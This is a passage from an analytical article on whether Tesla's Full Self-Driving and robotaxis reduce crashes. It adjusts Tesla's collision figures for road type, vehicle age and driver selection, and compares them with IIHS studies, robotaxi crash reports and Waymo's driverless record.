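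The complacency argument is therefore more convincing about the direction of the change than about its size. To measure the size, researchers would need to follow the same drivers from one software version to the next, and none of these studies does. Reagan and colleagues used different drivers for each version. The cars in *Finding windows of opportunity* ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the project, but the researchers did not analyse the effect of the updates. Nordhoff's interviewees compared Autopilot with FSD Beta from memory. MIT researchers are now filming Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods, which may help.

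Tesla could use its existing fleet to separate the effect of new software from the effect of experience. An update reaches some cars before others, so analysts could compare how attention changes among owners who have just received it and similar owners who are still waiting. Both groups would have gained the same amount of experience in the meantime, so a difference between them would point to the software. The analysts would have to apply one fixed definition of inattention to every version instead of counting warnings. Planting the same harmless errors in each version would be a better test.

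## Do crash rates fall once other differences are removed?

In October 2026, Tesla's figures showed cars with FSD on going nine times as far between major collisions as the estimated average American vehicle. Much of that gap exists because the two figures cover different cars, crashes and roads. After adjusting for the differences that Tesla's data can separate, the crash rate with FSD on is roughly half that of manual driving. Changes in drivers' attention could have raised or lowered that figure.

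### From nine times to three

The table gives Tesla's October figures for North America, which Tesla Mag copied from the company's safety page on the 27th. A minor collision is one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but does not fire an airbag or other restraint.

| Vehicle and driving mode | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
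| Tesla with FSD on | 6.01 million | 1.76 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 0.69 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, built before those features | 0.85 million | 0.29 million (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle (estimate) | 0.66 million | 0.23 million (estimate) |

A manually driven Tesla with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, goes 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the estimated US average. With FSD on, it goes 3.0 times as far as that, or about nine times the US average. Only the factor of 3.0 can reflect what FSD and its supervisor do.

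Tesla also advertises seven times fewer minor collisions and six times fewer off-highway collisions than the US average. Tesla says it had no comparable federal figures for either, so it took the ratios of minor to major collisions and of off-highway to overall collisions from its own manually driven cars and applied them to its US estimate. All three claims therefore depend on that estimate, and if it is wrong, they are all wrong.

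### Counting the same kind of crash

Tesla's estimate of the average US driver's crash rate counts every vehicle in a crash if at least one of them needed towing. It can therefore include a car that was still drivable, while a Tesla counts only if one of its own restraints deployed.

Comparing the same kind of crash greatly reduces Tesla's reported advantage. In an older claim, Tesla said that cars using FSD or Autopilot go ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, to compare only airbag crashes, which the federal data also record. His calculation reduced the figure from ten to about three, and two other traffic-safety researchers agreed with it (Reuters, published in full in the insurance magazine Carrier Management, 2026).

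Benedetti's figure of three happens to match the 3.0 above, but it compares Teslas with every other make and includes driving on Autopilot. If the same correction holds for the October figures, the average American vehicle has about one airbag crash per 2 million miles, a rate similar to that of a Tesla driven by hand. This is surprising because the average Tesla is far newer. Tesla's sensors may record airbag crashes that are never reported to the police, or Tesla owners may drive in riskier places. Koopman points out that Teslas have a mediocre insurance record for injury and medical claims.

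Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's count too. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was so badly damaged. Missing crashes make Teslas look safer than they are in a comparison with other makes. They would distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if crashes went missing more often in one mode than in the other.

### Comparing cars of the same age

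Teslas on American roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles. Many older vehicles lack emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Koopman told Reuters that Tesla's comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most, but not all, of this difference. The collision study in Tesla's submission to European regulators counts FSD miles only in cars with Hardware 4, the computer that Tesla began fitting in 2023. The manual group includes every Tesla with active safety features, some of which are about ten years old. Newer Teslas may have better brakes, headlights or emergency braking, which would make FSD look safer. Tesla could check this by limiting the manual group to Hardware 4 cars too.

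### Comparing the same kind of road

The same study separates North American collisions from January to October 2025 by type of road. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local roads are mostly residential.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, by hand | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | IRR (95% confidence interval) |
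|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

Across all roads, FSD's rate of major collisions was 39 per cent of the manual rate. But FSD drove a larger share of its miles on highways, where collisions are rarest. At the manual rate for each type of road, it would have had about 750 major collisions; it had 382, or 51 per cent as many. Adjusting for road type therefore cuts the apparent reduction from 61 per cent to 49 per cent. If FSD's mix of roads was similar in the year to October 2026, the same adjustment would lower the newer ratio of 3.0 to about 2.3.

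Koopman made a similar point about an earlier edition of Tesla's figures. On highways, a Tesla with FSD on went 1.8 times as far between major collisions as one driven by hand, which matches the IRR of 0.55 in the table. Koopman also objected that Tesla had not clearly defined "highway", since fast rural roads without a central barrier are much more dangerous than interstates. The submission to regulators partly resolves this by restricting the term to limited-access motorways.

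Adjusting for roads can remove nearly the whole of an apparent benefit, as happened with Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43 per cent lower crash rate than those driven by hand with active safety features. But 93 per cent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 per cent of manual miles. (These shares came from the MIT project that filmed Tesla drivers.)

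In a large American study that Goodall used, crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. If a freeway mile has a risk of 1 and any other mile a risk of 2, the average risk is

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.07

Manual: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.70.

The mix of roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37 per cent lower than the manual rate. After adjusting for the mix of roads, Goodall found that Autopilot's rate was only 10 per cent lower.

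Even that 10 per cent is uncertain, because it depends on how much riskier the slower roads are. In 2025, manually driven Teslas had major collisions 3.5 times as frequently off the highway as on it. Using 3.5 instead of 2 would put Autopilot's rate about a third above the manual rate. However, 3.5 may be too high, because Goodall's 55 mph cut-off includes some roads that Tesla would not call highways. The FSD figures do not need this assumption, because Tesla reports the collisions on each type of road.

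### Snow, darkness and traffic

Because Tesla does not control for weather, traffic or time of day, it tells regulators to read its comparisons as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

Its quarterly figures suggest that weather matters. On highways, FSD's major collision rate was 40 per cent of the manual rate from January to March 2025 and 62 per cent from April to September. If drivers tend to turn FSD off in snow and ice, this could explain the difference, because the worst winter miles would count as manual driving. The winter figure rests on only 25 FSD collisions, so part of the difference may be chance. But FSD's highway rate was also low in the sparse data for early 2024, with one collision where the manual rate would have produced about eight. Off the highway, the seasons differed less, at 44 per cent in January to March 2025 and 52 per cent in April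 to September.

Manual collisions on highways also cluster on certain days. The variance of the daily count was 3.7 times its average, whereas the two would be about equal if collisions were independent and equally likely every day. Storms and holiday traffic are plausible reasons, and people who drive manually on those days make FSD look safer.

There are no comparable figures for day and night, but even a modest imbalance would affect the overall collision rates. Suppose collisions are three times as frequent per mile at night, and that 10 per cent of FSD miles and 25 per cent of manual miles are at night. FSD's collision rate would then be 20 per cent lower than the manual rate, even if FSD made no difference to safety at any hour.

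### Comparing the same drivers

People who use FSD may be unusually careful, or live in places with wide, well-marked roads. Koopman estimates that Teslas that can run FSD had averaged only about 2,200 miles each with it on by November 2025. Many owners must therefore have used it rarely or never, so the regular users could differ a lot from other owners.

Tesla's own data show how large such differences can be. Teslas driven by hand with active safety features have 38 to 45 per cent fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America on the same type of road. On highways, the European manual rate is 0.117 per million miles, almost identical to the North American FSD rate of 0.118. Differences in drivers, speed limits and road layouts can therefore lower the highway crash rate as much as FSD appears to. FSD users and other American Tesla owners are surely more alike than Americans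 and Europeans are, so the differences between them probably account for a smaller gap.

Goodall calculated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise Tesla's crash rates by 11 per cent in a comparison with the general public. The adjustment matters more for the "nine times" claim than for the comparison among Teslas, because both groups in that comparison are Tesla owners.

Tesla's study of lane changes came closest to comparing the same people, because both groups were Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million by hand, so the rate per lane change was 99 per cent lower with FSD. The gap is hard to attribute to careful people choosing FSD, since the owners in both groups had chosen it.

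But the lane changes may have differed, because owners who leave routine ones to the software may do the rushed and awkward ones by hand. A lane change may also drop out of the FSD count if the driver takes over to stop it. A more informative test would compare how often regular FSD users and other owners crash when both are driving by hand. If the regular users still crash less, they are safer drivers or have safer routes, and Tesla could estimate how much of FSD's advantage that explains.

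### Results from Australia and Europe

Figures from other countries help show whether the American result depends on local conditions. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* (2026) covers the system's first year in Australia and New Zealand. Teslas had one collision, major or minor, per 1.78 million kilometres with FSD on and one per 1.07 million when driven manually, so the rate was 40 per cent lower with FSD. In North America's October figures, it was about 60 per cent lower when major and minor collisions are also combined.

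The Australian comparison includes about 90 collisions with FSD on, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 26 to 52 per cent. The comparison also doesn't separate driving by type of road. If Australians use FSD mainly on highways, as Americans do, the reduction on comparable roads would be smaller than 40 per cent.

Tesla's reported safety advantage in Europe has shrunk as more people have used the system. EVWire reports that in July 2026, after 65 million kilometres, Tesla put the crash rate in manual driving at 5.2 times the rate with the system. After 102 million kilometres, it put the ratio at 4.1. If the manual rate stayed the same, the ratio for the additional 37 million kilometres was only about three. The first users may have been more careful, or the early ratio may have been high by chance. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla FSD, incidenti 4,1 volte inferiori*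 (2026) notes that Tesla published these numbers shortly before a possible European vote on approving the system.

### Crashes soon after a takeover

Tesla counts collisions that happen between five and 30 seconds after a takeover as manual driving, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are. Outsiders can still calculate how many it would take to cancel FSD's advantage.

FSD had 382 major collisions, compared with the 750 or so expected from manual driving. To close that gap, Tesla would have to reclassify about 350 of the 12,668 manual collisions, or 2.8 per cent, as FSD collisions.

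If drivers take over once every six miles, as they did in MIT's Autopilot recordings, and travel at 40 mph, the stretches between five and 30 seconds after a takeover would make up about 0.35 per cent of manual miles. For 2.8 per cent of manual collisions to happen there, those stretches would have to be about eight times as dangerous as manual driving in general. They may well be more dangerous than average, because drivers take over at bad moments, but the five-second rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless those stretches are extremely dangerous.

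In June 2026, US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever requested the crash data behind Tesla's claims (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026). The agency could use those data to replace this estimate with a count. In their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), the senators also warn that Tesla's safety claims may influence how people use FSD. A driver who believes the car is nine times safer may see less reason to watch it.

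### Nissans that crashed less even on slow roads

IIHS compared cars that had partial automation with cars that didn't, whether or not anyone was using it, to avoid bias from drivers choosing when to switch it on. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. It covered Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus, which both keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead.

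The comparison cars had emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car leaves its lane, but no partial automation. Cicchino adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex, and counted only crashes that the automation could plausibly prevent. On limited-access roads, the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower rates of these crashes than the comparison cars.

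Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where ProPILOT Assist is of little use and drivers seldom turn it on. If the automation had caused the lower crash rates, the difference should have largely disappeared on these roads.

| Crashes by Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
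| Leaving the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The difference was at least as large on the slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners must have been lowering the crash rate. Headlights may be part of the reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones and the gap in lane departure crashes was widest in the dark. People who paid extra for the system may also have driven differently. Cicchino says it would have been easy to credit the automation if the study had covered only limited-access roads.

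The BMWs with partial automation had 11 per cent fewer lane departure crashes on limited-access roads, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, had earlier examined insurance claims for the same models. IIHS reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 per cent lower for Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking, and that ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction either.

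These results are weaker evidence against partial automation than they may seem, because Cicchino didn't know how often drivers used it. In one study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used the system for 8 to 20 per cent of their limited-access miles, depending on the version. If a system halved the crash rate while it was on, but drivers used it for only 20 per cent of those miles, the rate across all of them would fall by just 10 per cent. The BMW result is compatible with a reduction of that size and with no reduction at all.

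The Nissan and BMW systems were also early designs for highways. Only 6 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 happened on interstates and were of the kinds these systems might prevent. FSD also works at junctions and on city streets, so it could prevent (or cause) a much wider range of crashes. The study is little help in judging how safe FSD is, but it shows that a benefit can remain after several statistical adjustments even when the automation didn't cause it.

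### IIHS's statements and insurers' discounts

IIHS has sounded less certain in 2026 than it did two years earlier, when it compared partial automation with power windows. In June, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said that the institute did not see a benefit from partial automation. In July, IIHS president David Harkey told WTOP (2026), a Washington radio station, that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he also worried that they would encourage distraction.

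The two statements are compatible if Harkey meant a benefit is possible and Jermakian meant IIHS had not found one. Harkey didn't cite a new crash study in that interview, so the remark is a poor reason to think the evidence has changed.

Zurich Australia now offers cheaper premiums to Tesla drivers who use FSD, but this doesn't show that FSD prevents crashes. An insurer can profit from a discount without knowing why a group makes fewer claims. Many American insurers, for example, charge less to people with good credit scores, which don't themselves prevent crashes. techAU argues that Zurich's discount effectively confirms Tesla's data, because insurers care about claims and not about marketing. An insurer does lose money if it gives discounts to people who crash more, but Zurich offers this one through Tesla's own insurance programme, so it may also be a way to attract customers.

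NAMIC, the American association of mutual insurers, is more cautious about pricing automated driving. It says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can set different rates for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Premiums based on such data would be useful evidence about the cost of insuring FSD users, but they would still cover the car and its supervisor together, and usually the owner's manual driving as well.

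### How much room is left for attention

When types of road are compared separately, FSD's major collision rate is about half the manual rate. Three effects could affect this ratio. The software may prevent crashes that a person would have had. Drivers may watch the road more or less closely than they would when driving manually. FSD's miles may also be easier, or its drivers safer, in ways that Tesla hasn't measured. The observed ratio is the product of these three effects, so very different combinations fit it equally well.

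| Software, if attention stayed the same | Change in attention | Unmeasured differences | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, supervising makes drivers more attentive and prevents a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have. In the third, it makes them much less attentive, which alone would raise crashes by 60 per cent, but the software prevents more crashes than the inattention adds. In the last row, neither the software nor attention makes any difference. A halving of the crash rate is therefore consistent with either a substantial vigilance effect or substantial complacency.

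The change over time gives some reason to doubt the last row. Off the highway, FSD had about 80 per cent as many major collisions as manual driving would have had on the same types of road in 2024, and 48 per cent as many in 2025. A bias that stayed the same in both years, such as the five-second rule, cannot explain that improvement. Fear of the software cannot explain it either, because that fear should have faded as serious errors became rarer. Better software is the most likely reason, and Tesla released a major new version at the end of 2024. But FSD's mileage also grew about 4.5 times between the two years, so drivers and routes may have changed too.

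The improvement could have happened even if drivers became less attentive as the software got better, with crashes falling by less than they would have otherwise. On highways, FSD's crash rate rose by 17 per cent from 2024 to 2025, which growing complacency might explain. But there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024, so the rise could easily be chance. Tesla's statistical models also showed increases for manual driving, which, like FSD's, were not statistically significant.

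To separate attention from the other effects, analysts need to know how closely drivers were watching during the same miles that produced the crash rate. The IIHS and HLDI studies lacked this information. Tesla's cabin cameras collect it, but the company has published its attention and collision figures in separate studies. The gaze study used Tesla's European test staff, while the collision study covered ordinary owners in North America.

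## What happens when the supervising driver is taken away

If Tesla ran the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor, the difference in crash rates would show how many crashes the supervisor prevented. Its robotaxi service comes closest to this experiment. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car, and since 22 January 2026 some cars have carried passengers without one. The comparison is rough because Tesla chose which cars would run without an employee and when, and the software changed in the meantime.

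### Tesla's robotaxis with and without a monitor

At first, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Because nobody was in the driver's seat, the cars counted as more highly automated than ordinary Teslas using FSD and fell under different federal crash-reporting rules, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. Tesla has since removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California still requires them, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. Remote operators can still take control of a car without a monitor.

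In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026.

| Who could intervene | Crashes | Miles | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the car | 19 | About 800,000 for the first 14 crashes | 2 |
| Remote staff only | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 1 |
| Nobody | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

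The last row is blank because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators intervene (UA.News, *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*). A "driverless" mile may therefore have been driven by the software alone or by a remote operator.

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, three of them after the first monitors left. In Dallas, a Model Y had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the operator drove it into the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In an earlier Austin case, an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so without remote help it would probably have blocked the road instead of hitting something. Tesla still reported its system as engaged in all five, so anyone who simply counts the reports will attribute the operators'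 mistakes to the software.

The monitored cars had about one crash per 57,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, and the cars without monitors had about one per 83,000. Allowing for chance, the crash rate without monitors could be anywhere from about a third of the rate with monitors to a third above it. The figures don't show that removing the monitors made the cars less safe, but a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Newer software or easier streets could also have offset the loss of the monitors.

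The driverless cars' crash rate fell in September to about a third of its earlier level, though late reports may still add to the September total. The cars had 18 crashes in a little under a million miles by the end of August, and six in roughly the next million. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting worse, citing a rise in driverless crashes from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage was also growing quickly.

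Even a perfect comparison would measure what these monitors contributed, which may differ a lot from what an owner contributes. Monitors are trained employees whose job is to watch the car, whereas an owner using FSD may be distracted. But the owner can steer around an obstacle, while the monitors have no steering wheel or pedals in front of them.

Tesla also keeps human drivers for some of its harder testing. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes four crashes in September 2026 involving test versions of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, that had a steering wheel and a driver. One car was travelling at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and another crash sent someone to hospital. These crashes are in the federal file for driver-assistance systems. None of the 43 crashes in the robotaxi file happened on a highway. Comparing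 the two files would therefore make drivers look dangerous, because Tesla uses them where the risk is higher.

### Why one crash per 57,000 miles says little about FSD

In early 2026, several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles. Ordinary Teslas with FSD on have one major collision about every 6 million miles, roughly 100 times as far. The robotaxis behind the 57,000-mile figure had human monitors in them, so the gap can't show what happens when nobody is supervising, or that owners prevent 99 per cent of the crashes FSD would otherwise have.

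Most of the gap comes from what counts as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says the federal order covers any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Tesla counts a collision as major only if an airbag or another restraint deploys. Across the 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. One Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park, and a pickup truck rear-ended another that was stopped in traffic. If either crash had happened to an owner using FSD, it would be unlikely to appear in Tesla's major-collision count.

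Waymo's driverless cars can look about 200 times safer depending on which crashes are counted. They averaged about one reported crash per 98,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, which summarizes an analysis by Electrek. A crash that sets off an airbag in the Waymo car happens only about once every 20 million miles. If all reported crashes are counted, Tesla's cars without monitors are not clearly worse than Waymo's, since 24 crashes in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate of one per 98,000 miles.

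The roads and software differ as well. The robotaxis stay on city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile, while owners do more than half of their FSD driving on highways. The robotaxis also run a modified version of FSD.

The early figure was imprecise, too. Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that Electrek extrapolated that mileage from Tesla's earlier reports. Fortune gives about 700,000 miles by November 2025, whereas Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, gives roughly 500,000 for the same period. Even if 800,000 is right, 14 crashes are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

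The claim that robotaxis crashed four times as often as people has a similar problem. It relies on Tesla's estimate that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. EVXL shows that the ratio rises to nearly nine if only police-reported human crashes are counted, at one per 500,000 miles, and falls to 3.5 with a rough allowance for unreported ones. None of these human figures is likely to include every touch at walking pace, so the ratios can't establish that the robotaxis were worse than human drivers, though they may have been.

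### What zero injuries in 3.1 million miles can show

Tesla's robotaxi safety report covers only the cars without monitors. They drove 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, and Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions and 4.1 airbag collisions over that distance, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*.

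Tesla's injury count leaves out collisions in which the robotaxi did not make the first contact. Tesla gives the example of a crash that threw an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and put someone in hospital. This is probably the injury crash without a monitor that Motorhead found. Leaving it out is reasonable for judging the software, since the robotaxi was standing still. But Waymo counts injury crashes whoever caused them, so Tesla's zero isn't comparable with Waymo's injury rate. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles.

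The lack of airbag deployments is more useful because the outcome is easier to define. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right, cars no safer than those drivers would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting this far without one. Newer cars are a stricter comparison. At the rates for manually driven Teslas on busier town streets and residential roads, the expected number of deployments falls to between 2.4 and 3.1, and the chance of seeing none rises to between about 5 and 9 per cent. This is encouraging but not yet strong evidence that the driverless cars have fewer severe crashes than people do.

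The driverless record is weaker evidence about the supervisor's effect. At its 2025 rates on those streets, supervised FSD would be expected to have between one and two major collisions over the same distance, with a 16 to 30 per cent chance of none. At 95 per cent confidence, the driverless record rules out only a rate above about one airbag crash per million miles, which is roughly 1.6 times the supervised rate on residential roads and 2.5 times the rate on busier town streets. Removing the supervisor could therefore have more than doubled the rate of major collisions on the busier streets without the increase being detectable.

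Tesla also ran the service only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in September 2026, which excluded the late-night hours when crash rates are generally higher. Only 113,000 of the 3.1 million miles were in rain. A crash count also omits errors that happen to end harmlessly. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is looking into reports of robotaxis speeding near schools, where no one was hit.

In July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Federal files list six crashes without a monitor in May and June alone, so "notable" must have excluded some reported crashes. The later safety report is better because it specifies which outcomes it counts.

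### Waymo's record without anyone at the wheel

Waymo has a much longer driverless record, with 271.3 million miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. Its cars have no supervising driver, so its crash rate doesn't depend on how often one misses an error. The rate reflects all of the system's dangerous errors, including those a driver would have caught. There is also no driver to take over before a difficult junction, which would shift the risk there from the system's record to the human's.

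| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo car or, for humans, the driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that drove mainly in San Francisco would look much more dangerous than it is if compared with a national average. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported.

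Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't adjust for time of day because its mileage data for them are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without emergency braking. Critics quoted by Infobae say that much of Waymo's advantage may therefore reflect modern braking technology. The advantage would be smaller against sober people in new cars, although only a very large difference between drivers could explain a 95 per cent reduction.

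The IIHS study of Waymo by Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the study found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports. Waymo now reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there, but that figure covers a later period and more serious crashes, so both findings can be right.

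Some crashes would still happen even if the software made no dangerous errors. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, in which one vehicle hits another from behind. Waymo had 48 per cent fewer of these than the benchmark, but 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. A car has less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it runs a red light.

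Waymo hasn't removed people entirely. Its remote staff can advise a car in ambiguous situations, and the software may accept or reject the advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, the company said its remote staff had not driven the cars except in training, where they had used a tool that moves a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph. Waymo's record is therefore a cleaner measure of software than Tesla's, but only of Waymo's software. FSD uses different sensors and was developed separately, so without a driver it could be much better or much worse.

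### Replaying the takeovers

A company can keep the supervisor and still estimate how its software would do alone. It can use counterfactual simulation, which simulates what would have happened without each intervention.

Suppose a test driver brakes when the car is 40 metres from a stopped lorry. Engineers start the simulation from the recorded positions and speeds at that moment and let the software carry on. If the software would have braked at 30 metres and stopped in time, the takeover was unnecessary. If it would have hit the lorry, they record a simulated crash and estimate its severity from the speed of impact. The crash rate for the software alone is then

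(actual crashes + simulated crashes) ÷ miles driven.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the company estimated from simulations that the operators had prevented another 29. The actual rate was one contact per 339,000 miles, while the estimated rate for the software alone was one per 130,000. By that estimate, supervision made the software look 2.6 times better than it was, at least at avoiding these mostly minor contacts.

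These figures don't measure how often the operators missed a software error. Other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all the contacts, so many of the 18 were not software errors that an operator had failed to correct.

Intervention counts without simulation are easier to find. The best-known source has long been California's annual disengagement reports, which Waymo, Zoox and other companies testing there have filed. These reports are a poor way to rank companies, because one company may tell its operators to take over sooner than another does. They also exclude takeovers by FSD owners, because the state treats FSD as driver assistance.

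Simulation can account for unnecessary takeovers, but it introduces other biases. If a simulated cyclist rides exactly as the real one did in the recording, the simulation will produce crashes that a real cyclist would have avoided by swerving. If simulated road users react too quickly, it will miss crashes that would have happened. Early takeovers make these errors worse because more of the drive has to be simulated. Later takeovers give better data but put the operator and everyone nearby at more risk.

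The company usually also owns the simulator, chooses its assumptions and decides whether to publish. I would trust such estimates more if outsiders could rerun a random sample of the cases. A company can also compare its predictions with what happened in driverless miles. Waymo's later figure of about one reported crash per 98,000 driverless miles is of the same order of magnitude as its 2020 estimate, though the cities and the software had changed by then.

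Waymo also uses simulation to compare its software with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Engineers can put both in the same emergency and see which one avoids the crash. Crash records can't provide this comparison because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate for them.

A clean record is a weak substitute for this kind of analysis, as Tesla's European test fleet shows. Its operators intervene as little as possible, and it covered 793,000 miles by one of Tesla's counts and about 994,000 by another without a collision due to FSD's performance. But even over the longer distance, Teslas driven by hand on the same mix of roads would be expected to have only about 0.4 major collisions at North American rates, or 0.25 at European rates. Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles by hand in Europe to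 collect training data, and they had no collisions either.
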